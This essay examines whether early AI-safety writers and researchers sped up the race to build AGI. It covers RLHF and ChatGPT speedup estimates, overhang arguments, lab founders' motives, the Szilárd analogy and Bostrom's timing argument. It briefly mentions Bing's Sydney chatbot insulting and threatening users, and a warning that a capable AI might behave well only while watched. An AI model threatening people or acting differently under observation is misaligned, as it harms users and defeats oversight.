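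Christiano replied that many other things had helped, including a free and simple chat page, a stronger underlying model, and a public that had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was. He had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. Habryka's best reply came a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. It called itself Sydney and was soon insulting and threatening people. Outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that no company could build a business on such a model. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways earlier models without RLHF did not.

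Habryka seems right that RLHF was valuable to companies, mainly because it makes embarrassing answers rarer, a benefit that ordinary tests hardly measure. Christiano also seems right that ChatGPT's success had several causes. Some readers thought Character.AI had impressed people mainly by imitating dialogue.

The two men also disagreed about how much one product can matter. Christiano objected that if people credit billions of dollars of investment to every famous event, from the founding of OpenAI to each decision at Google, the effects will add up to far more than the total to be explained. He later noticed a flaw in his objection. If yearly investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because many of them would cancel out. Another reader pointed out that if a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully claim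 responsibility for all of it. Adding up separate estimates for GPT-3, RLHF and ChatGPT therefore can't give the total effect of the worried researchers, since each may have depended on the others.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they discussed dates. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to this, an increase of 2% to 5%, and thought the extra money might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He guessed that the ChatGPT release would bring it forward by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka thought the new money was three to five times as effective as average AI spending because more of it aimed directly at AGI. That would turn Christiano's week or two into 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of the difference came mainly from Habryka's fear that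 ChatGPT had a small chance of making the race much worse. After seeing ChatGPT's user numbers, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Counting the weeks by which AI was sped up leaves out what Habryka worried about most, the number of companies in the race. With Microsoft and Google both fully committed, he expected AI to become much harder to regulate, whether or not AGI came sooner.

Christiano conceded two points that critics seldom mention. The first was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He had hoped it would quickly lead to better ways of supervising AI, but most of the follow-up work needed much larger models than he had expected. He also thought the strongest argument that people worried about AI had done harm was about their role in training language models, more than about RLHF. If he is right, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 deserves more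 attention than it gets in arguments about ChatGPT.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Besides arguing that his influence was small, Christiano thinks that slowing AI down in 2018 would have achieved less than it seems, because of the overhang it would have left. If nobody had made language models useful, companies would have underestimated them for longer. Once they noticed their mistake, they would have rushed to invest and make all the easy improvements. He expects such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of holding RLHF back.

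Christiano gives the cost of training as an example. He would much rather the most expensive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion by the time AI can transform the world. If the most anyone could spend is $100 billion, a developer already spending $10 billion can increase its budget only tenfold, but one spending $1 billion can increase it a hundredfold, perhaps within a year or two. He also believes that most useful safety research will happen when people can study models close to the dangerous kind, so he would rather have those models early and improve them slowly.

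How much an event speeds up AI in the long run depends heavily on how much of the gain is later lost to slowing. Suppose, as an invented example, that an event brings progress forward by 12 months and later slowing cancels a fraction *f* of that gain. The lasting shift is then 12 × (1 − *f*) months.

| Fraction cancelled, *f* | Lasting shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months |
| 1 | none |

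If *f* is 0, AGI arrives a full year earlier. If *f* is 1, it arrives when it would have anyway, but in the meantime researchers have had stronger models to study and governments have had less time to prepare for those models. The fraction could also be negative, because early progress may attract money for new chip factories or produce AI that helps with AI research, which would increase the gain. If *f* is −0.25, the same event brings AGI forward by 15 months.

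Nobody can observe how quickly a world without ChatGPT would have caught up, but evidence about chips would help settle the value of *f*. If chip factories take so long to build that the money arriving after ChatGPT only raised prices, spending it earlier gained little, and *f* is high. If manufacturers responded by building extra capacity, *f* is lower. The investment figures that Ngo cites suggest a good deal of new capacity. It would also help to know whether researchers are running out of easy improvements, so that each advance needs more people and computing power than the one before. AI has not obviously slowed since 2023, which counts against a value near 1, but spending has grown so fast that it could be hiding a slowdown.

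Ngo thinks the burden of proof should be on people who expect a high *f*, because work normally builds on earlier work, so doing one thing sooner usually brings forward everything after it. He also argues that the defence no longer fits with what many of its supporters believe. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve its own software very quickly without needing more chips. In that case, a shortage of chips will not slow progress later, and every earlier advance in software has brought that moment closer. Ngo himself does not expect this to happen.

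A reader of Christiano's post raised a more basic objection, that people might use the extra time to decide not to rush. Christiano's argument assumes that developers would pursue the unused possibilities as soon as they noticed them. That was a fair prediction about companies in 2018, but it treats their behaviour as something that neither researchers nor governments could change.

### How the estimates compare

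There is no agreed measurement of how much DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI. The published numbers are personal guesses about different questions.

| Who guessed | What they imagine away | What would have come later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks, before he raised his estimate of its impact |
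| Ellen | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

Remmelt Ellen's 2025 guess is by far the largest, but his and Christiano's could both be true. OpenAI did far more than one researcher or one release, and a chatbot that arrives years early might not bring AGI forward by as much. Ellen's figure still looks high, since Google had LaMDA in 2021 and Character.AI had a public chatbot in 2022. But both came after GPT-3, and nobody knows how soon Google or Shazeer would have built such large models without OpenAI's example.

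Ngo's series, the most thorough recent criticism, gives no number for the speedup. One reader commenting on his August 2026 post thanked him for making the case in "vibes" and hoped somebody would attempt it with numbers.

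## Which part of the argument did the work

Even if the early writers brought AGI forward by only a few months, it matters which of their claims had that effect, because that determines what they should have said instead. If the hope of rescue drew people in, the writers should have promised less, and if fear did, they should have been more careful about whom they frightened. A founder who acted because AGI seemed inevitable might have stayed out if the writers had treated stopping it as a real possibility, while one who trusted himself to build it carefully needed to hear that no team could yet know its machine was safe.

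### Who built and who stayed out

People who thought hard about AGI accepted different parts of the argument, so one can compare what they did next. Wei Dai believed in the danger but stayed out of the race to build AGI. He says his doubts about human judgement led him to oppose the Singularity Institute's plan and, much later, to decide against investing in Anthropic.

| Who | Danger | Remedy | Inevitability | First-mover advantage | Trust in own care | What they did |
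|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Yes | Unclear | No | Feared it | No | Argued against building |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, once the theory was ready | Worked on theory |
| Altman in 2015 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-founded OpenAI |
| Anthropic's founders in 2021 | Yes | Hoped so | Yes | Partly | Yes | Founded Anthropic |
| LeCun in 2013 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Did not arise | Built Facebook's laboratory |

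Neither the remedy claim nor the danger claim separates the people who built AI from those who didn't. Altman helped found OpenAI while doubting the remedy claim, and Yudkowsky believed it but never built anything. LeCun ran a large laboratory without accepting the danger claim. But his laboratory was not trying to beat anyone to AGI, and Zuckerberg fully committed Meta to the race only after ChatGPT.

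Wei Dai differs from the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in that they thought AGI was inevitable and trusted themselves to build it. The second difference probably matters more. One participant in the debate about the institute's plan recalls believing, when he entered the field in the 2010s, that nobody could stop AI research. He worked on theory that might help somebody build a minimal AGI able to shut the research down. He now thinks nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody will anyway, it might be right to get there first, provided one has a way to make the machine truly aligned. He did not think he had one, so his belief in inevitability did not lead him to start a company.

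Many academics who worry about AI hold a similar view. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, is one of the best known. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that developers are racing towards AGI although nobody knows how to make one behave morally, or even as its makers intend. Anyone who believes that has no careful team to support. But Bengio became alarmed only after ChatGPT came out, so his example is weak evidence of how people reasoned in 2010 or 2015.

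Yudkowsky's row is hard to explain simply, because he accepted all five claims and still did not race. He wanted a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built the machine, he distrusted neural networks, and he never had the money to build much. Only the first two reasons concern his beliefs, and he might have behaved differently with a billion dollars.

### Why the comparison is weak

Self-selection is the main problem with inferring causes from such a table. People who want to run an AI laboratory have a motive to conclude that they would run it well, so their trust in their own care could result from the decision to build rather than cause it. In the discussion under the first post of his series, Ngo describes a similar loop, in which a person thinks altruistic people should have more power, gains some, and counts the gain as an improvement in the world, mostly because they believe in themselves.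 Wei Dai replies that this has little to do with calculating consequences, since religions and political movements also use their own goodness as a reason to seek power.

Most people who accepted the danger could not have founded OpenAI even if they had wanted to, so the fact that they didn't is poor evidence about their beliefs. Comparing two possible investors in Anthropic gives slightly better evidence. Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai both feared AGI, yet Tallinn led the company's first large funding round while Wei Dai chose not to invest. Tallinn presumably had more confidence in the Amodeis, or in what an investor could achieve from the inside. But they are only two people, and they differ in many other ways.

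Comparing the same person at two times may be more informative, since it holds temperament roughly constant. Within a few months in 2015, Altman went from asking governments to regulate AI to wanting to build it himself. He thought it was dangerous throughout, and the most obvious change in his written reasoning is that he concluded nobody could stop it. In the same year, Musk went from paying for safety research to paying for a laboratory, and his fear that DeepMind would win seems to have played the same role as Altman's conclusion.

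A commenter on Ngo's series doubts even this. He thinks Altman saw a chance to gain power and took it, rather than trying to prevent a bad outcome and getting it wrong. If so, inevitability was only the reason Altman gave. It could still have mattered, because Altman needed Musk to provide money and researchers to turn down better-paid jobs. He needed a reason that people who feared AGI would accept, and the early writers had made this one familiar.

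### The hope of rescue and the alarm

The best evidence that hope came before fear concerns Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai cites an article that says Legg first encountered the idea of AGI at a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in a reply to Dai that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger then. If the article is right, Yudkowsky influenced Legg as an enthusiast for AGI, before he began warning about it. But Legg credits Kurzweil's book for his expectations, and he was working for Goertzel at about that time, so the talk was at most one of several influences.

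At OpenAI the hope of rescue was less important, since Altman did not think a helpful superintelligence was the likely result. The claim that AI would rescue humanity may still have made people less willing to give up AGI. Someone who expects AGI to end disease will see a permanent ban as an enormous loss, and will be more inclined to believe that a ban is impossible. This is a guess, since I have not seen a document in which a founder reasons this way.

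Another commenter under Ngo's post thinks the warnings alone were enough to start a race. He argues that drawing attention to the importance of AGI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it, either because they don't believe in the danger or because they do and decide that winning is the best way to influence how things turn out. He thinks the founders of the AI companies are a mixture of the two. He adds that if this is right, the early writers may not have made a mistake, because it's unclear that they had a better option.

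Holden Karnofsky, who took the board seat at OpenAI for Open Philanthropy, later described the first of these two routes in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI has to explain both that AI could be extremely powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so the friend may accept it, miss the second, and rush to make sure the right people build AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this in several significant cases, but he does not identify them. He is most worried about governments, which are more used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that threaten every country.

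His story is plausible for an official who hears about AGI in a short briefing. It fits the founders badly, because Altman and Legg had both publicly warned of the danger before they founded their AI companies. They already understood the second point, so explaining the danger better would have done little to stop them unless it had also convinced them that they could not handle it.

If any warning about AI leads a few people to join the race, it matters who hears it. Ngo contrasts Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's conferences, which reached famous and wealthy people, with Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The fan fiction had no prestige, but Ngo thinks it was much better at finding people who could think clearly about alignment. Its readers may be just as tempted to build AGI as a billionaire is, but only the billionaire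 can start a laboratory right away. In 2015 hardly anyone else was funding AGI research, so one or two rich people persuaded to build it were enough to change the field.

Giving no warning would also have had drawbacks. Byrnes thinks the early publicity probably brought AGI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment. He leans towards telling people when their lives are at risk, whatever the strategic effect.

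### The institute's own plan

Wei Dai thinks the early rationalist community was already at fault. Ngo's opening post praises that community for its intellectual clarity and blames much of what followed on people who wanted prestige and power. Wei Dai replies that the same community planned for years to have a small team, possibly with just one philosopher, build a Friendly AI that would improve itself. He also objects to Ngo's complaint that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI too little, because he says more money in 2016 would have funded that plan.

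Ngo answers that this kind of plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand what agents are and how they reason, before anyone spent large sums on machines they didn't understand. If the researchers got nowhere, they would have built nothing, and if they succeeded, they would have understood their situation much better and could have chosen again. OpenAI's approach lacked this protection because every partial success produced a more capable system.

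He also asks for evidence that MIRI still meant to build an AI in 2016. Wei Dai has a little. He could not find a clear retraction of the plan as MIRI stated it around 2013, and a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 later told him it had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. By then MIRI was instead thinking about a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task, such as preventing others from building dangerous machines. Oliver Habryka, who has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembers milder aims among the researchers he knew, who were trying to make technical progress, build up the field, and help important people make better decisions. He concedes that he knows much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential.

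MIRI failed without building anything, which supports Ngo. But in the debate over his 2025 post, Wei Dai had already explained that this might have been luck, because Yudkowsky's ideas for a safe AI fell far short of working. Wei Dai thinks that if they had come close, a confident team might have switched on a machine with a flaw nobody had noticed, and MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world itself. Ngo's reply depends on the team being able to tell a finished theory from one that is nearly right, which again raises the question of whether people can trust themselves to be careful enough.

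Wei Dai argues that Yudkowsky's plan to build Friendly AI "predictably inspired others" to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money. Byrnes distinguishes Yudkowsky's attempt to build Friendly AI from his telling a great many people that superintelligence would matter enormously, and sees little sign that the attempt sped anything up. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind to beat MIRI, and he guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail, since DeepMind took a completely different technical approach.

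Byrnes seems right about competition, since nobody appears to have feared that MIRI would win. But MIRI's example could have mattered in another way. When the people most worried about AGI say that a small, careful group should build it, they make building it sound like a responsible ambition, and others can adopt that ambition without the years of theory. Sutskever's 2017 description of OpenAI's mission, which used Yudkowsky's word "friendly", suggests that this happened to some extent. MIRI would also have found it hard to ask others to stop while it planned to continue.

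### Szilárd and the German bomb

Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, looks for lessons in the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he became afraid that Hitler would get a bomb first. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt warning about German research and urging an American response. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Albert Einstein signed it because Roosevelt knew of Einstein but had never heard of Szilárd.

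The Germans never made a comparable effort. In 1942 their leaders decided against a full-scale project, partly because they expected it to take three or four years and needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and kept going. Towards the end of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left the project, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in July Szilárd organised a petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

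Belfield estimates that the scientists' fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but his account gives the letter too much credit. The letter's requests were for official contact with the physicists, a supply of uranium, and help with experiments. The government's first grant was about $6,000, and the large project began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Szilárd's warning helped to interest officials, but it took new technical evidence and a war to make them spend heavily.

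One reader also objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi bomb was a real and terrible possibility in 1939. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Another reader pointed out that he had mostly chosen cases in which people overestimated their rivals, though people have also underestimated them. Belfield accepts this too, and says he wanted to offer a cautionary tale rather than establish how often such mistakes happen.

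The parallel between OpenAI and the Manhattan Project is closest in what happened after the work began. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because Google was so far ahead. By early 2023 Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, so that reason had largely gone, but OpenAI did not slow down. By then it had employees, investors, a product and new rivals, including one run by its former staff. Rotblat's colleagues likewise found it easier to stay than to leave when their reason for joining no longer applied.

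The parallel with the atomic bomb fails as an account of how OpenAI began. Belfield first advises making sure that you are actually in a race. In 2015 Altman could have checked and found that DeepMind existed, was well funded, and openly intended to build AGI. He would have done better to ask whether its founders were as dangerous as he feared, since one of them, Legg, had been warning about AGI for years. The case for racing is also weaker than it was in 1939. Szilárd could reasonably expect an American bomb to protect Americans from a German one, but a company that wins the race with an AI it cannot control protects nobody, including itself.

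One reader suggested a case closer to the charge against Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Western warnings about germ warfare, and calls to ban it, gave Japanese officers the idea and led them to assume that Western countries already had such weapons.

### Talk of a race

Belfield mainly fears that people who care about AI safety will one day support an American crash programme because they believe China has one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, had argued in 2018 that describing AI as a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet. They said such talk makes careful discussion harder and can help bring about a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety. They argued about likely effects and did not measure how anyone had responded to such language.

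*Against racing to AGI* argues against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race. It replies that racing isn't in anyone's interest, because countries could get most of the benefits at much lower risk by cooperating, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. This challenges the weakest part of the claim that a race is inevitable, since a government that believes cooperation is impossible will not try it, and so will find no evidence that it could have worked. But the argument holds only if the rival sees its interests the same way, which one government cannot ensure alone.

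In OpenAI's case the rhetoric worked on a much smaller scale. The founders needed no national rivalry, only a competitor they distrusted.

### What the writers could have said instead

In 2004, Wei Dai suggested that the institute instead put more effort into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and explore other routes to a better future, such as making people more intelligent before anyone built a superintelligence. Byrnes doubts that greater intelligence would have helped, because existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, and having more of them might simply speed up both. Highlighting the dangers would still have raised the alarm, so if alarm alone draws people into the race, Wei Dai's version would have drawn some too, though the warnings would have come from people who were not planning to build a superintelligence themselves.

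Karnofsky recommends more specific messages: that a misaligned AI threatens whoever builds it, that a capable AI might behave well only while someone is watching, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they release a powerful system. The second message would have been the most useful to the founders. Altman and Musk already knew that AGI could kill its makers, but they had less reason to doubt that good people would notice problems if they tested their systems carefully. Yudkowsky had given a version of this warning in 2008, but his institute's ambition suggested that a careful enough group could be an exception.

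A commenter under Ngo's post is blunter and thinks the field should have followed ethics a five-year-old could understand, which meant telling the truth, not speeding AI up, and not founding companies that speed it up. In a related exchange, one commenter doubts that firm rules prevent self-deception, since people can choose convenient rules or convenient readings of them, and serious people disagree about what integrity requires. Another grants this but replies that rules are harder to rewrite once a community has agreed on them. Forecasts of what will help are always changing, so people who rely on them can easily change their minds for convenient reasons and hardly notice.

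*What just happened?* proposes something less strict: an honest public discussion of what went wrong. People would decide whom to work for and fund partly by who is willing to take part. Ngo says he holds alignment researchers to account because he thinks they are more ethical than other powerful groups. No rule set by the alignment community could have bound Altman or Musk, who were not members in any strong sense. But OpenAI's reputation for safety depended heavily on the researchers who agreed to work there, and Amodei's team built GPT-3. If those researchers had believed that nobody was yet careful enough to build AGI, Altman would have had to hire other people and find another way to reassure the public.

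## What the early writers say about their own influence

Yudkowsky had already taken back one message before any of the three companies existed. As a teenager he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 1996 he wrote that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves. Ben Goertzel, who met him in those years, recalls that he seemed to think he was the only person on the planet clever enough to create AGI, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile. Yudkowsky later told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

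Yudkowsky explained the change in essays he wrote in the autumn of 2008. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it, so its makers only needed to make it intelligent. Late in 2002 he looked back at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of the essays, describes someone else who wanted to build AGI, understood the danger, and lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought it would be too proud to say this about himself, because it would have confirmed his importance just when he had discovered how little he understood.

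Yudkowsky regrets a plan that he never carried out. He doesn't discuss whether his early enthusiasm had influenced anyone else, and in 2008 he had little reason to, since DeepMind did not exist. But if Shane Legg heard him speak in 2000, according to the article Wei Dai cites, the views Yudkowsky later disowned had already reached a future founder. Yudkowsky concluded that the builders of a superintelligence would need to understand far more than he had, not that nobody should build one.

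His point about pride applies to anyone who confesses to starting the AI race, because confessing also means claiming to have changed history.

### Yudkowsky on the founding of OpenAI

Yudkowsky blames other people for OpenAI. In 2021, during an argument on Twitter about how much respect billionaires deserve, he wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought nothing else the people involved had done mattered much by comparison. He criticized Musk most, saying that people working on AI had begun to cooperate and that Musk wrecked this by making the problem about who would own the technology.

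Yudkowsky told the story at more length in February 2023 on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. In remarks that Quotewise reproduces, he said that OpenAI came out of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster, and that it was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". OpenAI's founders worried that a secret elite would control AI. Yudkowsky thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely, so openness and speed were exactly the wrong ideals. He said he realised in 2015 what humanity was going to choose.

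The conference was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which led first to Musk's gift for safety research. OpenAI was founded eleven months later, and Altman's email proposing it mentioned Google but no conference. So Yudkowsky makes the connection sound more direct than it was. His complaint about openness also fits OpenAI's public announcement better than its founders' private plans, since Sutskever wrote as early as January 2016 that they need not share the science. His other complaint, that nobody knew how to build AGI safely, applies just as well to a secretive company.

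His account also gives the critics some support. People who feared AI organised a meeting to reduce the danger, and one of the richest men there helped to start an AI company later that year. Yudkowsky thinks Musk and Altman responded badly to a sound warning, which is compatible with the view that someone was always likely to do so.

### The confession that others attribute to him

Yudkowsky has clearly admitted failing to prevent a disaster, but not contributing to one. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and he put humanity's chance of survival at about zero, according to TIME (2023). He meant that nobody was going to solve alignment in time. People who discuss him online sometimes say he has also admitted that his own work made things worse, by getting people interested in AI and helping DeepMind and OpenAI to start, but they tend to give no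 source or to rely on a vague memory of his tweets about Musk.

Altman's post crediting Yudkowsky with the decision to start OpenAI gave Yudkowsky an obvious chance to accept or reject the blame. The New York Times profile quotes that post, and TIME's profile opens with a selfie Altman posted a few weeks later with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Neither profile includes an answer from Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence about what he thinks, because he writes a great deal elsewhere.

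Yudkowsky's other beliefs come close to implying that his influence did harm. He told a Times reporter that the AI companies were "crazed mad scientists driving headlong toward disaster", and he had introduced the founders of one of them, DeepMind, to Peter Thiel. If DeepMind would have started later or smaller without Thiel's money, then by Yudkowsky's own standards the introduction was harmful.

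He could reply that DeepMind would have found money elsewhere, which would fit his 2022 claim that Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off. But if one company's absence makes so little difference, it is hard to see how OpenAI's launch could have ruined humanity's chances, since somebody else would presumably have launched something similar.

The two claims are consistent if the events of 2015 did harm by making cooperation harder, rather than by making AI arrive sooner. One leading laboratory might have agreed to stop, but two that distrusted each other would find this much harder. In that case, OpenAI did more harm than DeepMind, and the introduction to Thiel was a smaller mistake than it looks. Yudkowsky may well believe this, given what he says about Musk, though it requires some confidence that Hassabis or Google would have stopped.

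By 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky had largely lost interest in which company was ahead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die. When asked which company he was rooting for, he said that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that "None of this makes a difference" (quoted in DT Next). He wants the law to treat all the companies alike.

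This differs sharply from his 2008 chapter, in which one careful group could save everybody by being first. The condition about present techniques doesn't completely rule out success by a group with a much better theory, so he may not have given up the old hope. But he no longer thinks any existing group could act on it, and he now wants an international treaty to shut down AI development, the kind of plan he used to think impossible.

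The Times reporter also asked Yudkowsky whether he should worry more about present harms, such as lost jobs. Yudkowsky answered that this was like telling Leo Szilárd to spend his time on factory workers poisoned by radium paint. He meant that Szilárd had seen a much larger danger coming. The comparison is awkward for someone accused of helping to start the AI race, because Szilárd's warning to Roosevelt helped to start the American bomb project.

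In the same profile, the reporter says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, somewhat sheepishly, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Altman was teasing an opponent when he credited Yudkowsky, but these employees are describing their own decisions. Presumably some of them joined to work on safety, and some would have gone into AI anyway. Still, Yudkowsky may have helped the companies more by inspiring people to work for them than by persuading their founders, and he seems to have said even less about his influence on employees than about his influence on founders.

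### Bostrom on speed

Bostrom has written far more about when superintelligence should arrive than about whether his books made it arrive sooner. In 2003 he wanted it developed as soon as possible, with great care. *Racing to the Precipice*, which he wrote in 2013 with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team decides how many precautions to take, knowing that they will slow it down. The danger rises with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It also rises when teams know more about everyone's capabilities, because a team that knows it is barely ahead or behind has the most to gain from skipping precautions. Anyone who applied this model in 2015 would have been wary of founding a laboratory to compete with DeepMind.

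In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that Altman recommended, Bostrom also moves away from haste. He writes that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad for humanity's long-term future because it would leave less time to work out how to control a superintelligence, though he does not think the case is conclusive. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But he is no more hopeful about restraint than he was in 2003. He compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and says the chance that they will all have the sense to put it down is almost negligible.

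Because the advice changed but the claim of inevitability stayed, the book may have tempted readers to build AI more than Bostrom intended. A reader who believes that AI is dangerous, and that someone unprepared is bound to build it, can easily decide to take charge of it. Altman reasoned in much the same way in his email to Musk.

Three weeks before that email, Bostrom discussed the same subject with an Open Philanthropy researcher who was looking into what the foundation should fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he agreed that bringing talented people into AI would be one of the more efficient ways to speed it up. He thought it would be better to bring them into AI safety, or to recruit people who were especially conscientious or cared about the long term. He also thought that adding 100 people each to safety research and AI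 development would be clearly good on balance, even if faster AI was harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people work on safety and 10,000 on developing AI. If 100 people join each group, the first triples and the second grows by 1%. The reasoning is sound as long as the two groups do different work. In the following years their work often overlapped, as the histories of RLHF and GPT-3 show. Some of the 100 people added to safety would then, in effect, have been developing AI, and they were the sort of people who could have made a large difference there.

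Bostrom said in that conversation only that his conclusion would hold if faster AI was harmful, not that it was. He was more definite about nanotechnology, the danger that superintelligence was supposed to remove in his 2003 paper. He thought faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, partly because it might produce better computers and so hasten AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) Bostrom returns to speed with a different question. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and sets aside future generations. All these people will die without a superintelligence, so he compares building one to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If an average person has 40 years left, and a friendly superintelligence could extend that to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a young adult, then building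 it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *p* below about 97%.

That compares building a superintelligence now with never building one, which is seldom the real choice. Waiting a year may make it safer, but some people will die in the meantime. Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.8% of people die each year and that building it now carries a 20% risk. A person alive today then has an 80% chance of benefiting if the builders go ahead and a 0.992 × (0.80 + *d*) chance if they wait a year, where *d* is the fall in risk. Waiting is better when *d* is more than about 0.65 percentage points. For someone who cares equally about all future generations, almost any fall in risk would justify waiting a year.

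Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is therefore to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's new paper isn't quite a change of mind, although it sounds like a return to his 2003 position. He had already argued in *Astronomical waste* that people who count future generations should put safety far ahead of speed, and the new paper leaves those generations out. His 2026 argument for speed also differs from his 2003 one, which was that superintelligence would protect humanity from other inventions. The new argument is that it would save individuals from old age. Someone running an AI company could use this to defend going fast even if no careless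 rival existed and no other technology threatened anyone. The plan also assumes that whoever gets there first will be able to stop, but his own 2013 model suggests that they will be tempted to keep going if several rivals are close behind.

### Jaan Tallinn's "Plan A"

In an April 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said that Hassabis had wanted to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer, which is roughly what Bostrom now recommends. The plan failed once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, came along. Staff and ideas move between these companies so freely that none is far ahead, and a company that stopped would just drop out of the race.

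Tallinn is a good witness on this point because he had known Hassabis since about 2011 and sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. But he also led Anthropic's first large funding round. By his own account, he funded one of the companies that made it impossible for DeepMind, another of his investments, to do what he had hoped. OpenAI had probably ruined that plan already by 2021, so Anthropic was at most a further obstacle.

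Tallinn is the best-documented case of Yudkowsky persuading a wealthy person. Around 2008, while still at Skype, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays and wrote a program to sort them into an order that was easier to read. He emailed Yudkowsky after concluding that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read. In March 2009 they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, based on an April 2023 interview. He also met Amodei through MIRI.

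Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and hoped to steer them towards safety. He put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. By the time of the interview, he thought the strategy had been doomed, and said "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had just declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He complained that people were worried in private but avoided acting in public. Anthropic answered that its policy was not to sign petitions.

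In the 2015 conversation, Bostrom warned that if a donor pays for a safe branch of biology, other funders may move their money to a dangerous branch nearby. Tallinn's plan had the same weakness, because an investor he displaced from one AI company could put the money into a competitor. The plan could reduce careless investors' influence only if they had no other AI companies to invest in, and after ChatGPT they had many.

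Tallinn's other reason for investing was to have influence, but it is doubtful how much he got. When Hsu asked in 2026 whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay releasing its Mythos model, he said he had not, at least directly. He explained that the company's board had grown and that events moved too fast for someone who did not live nearby. He added that he did not think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. This is easy to believe, because he admired the decision to delay Mythos and so had no reputational reason to understate his part in it.

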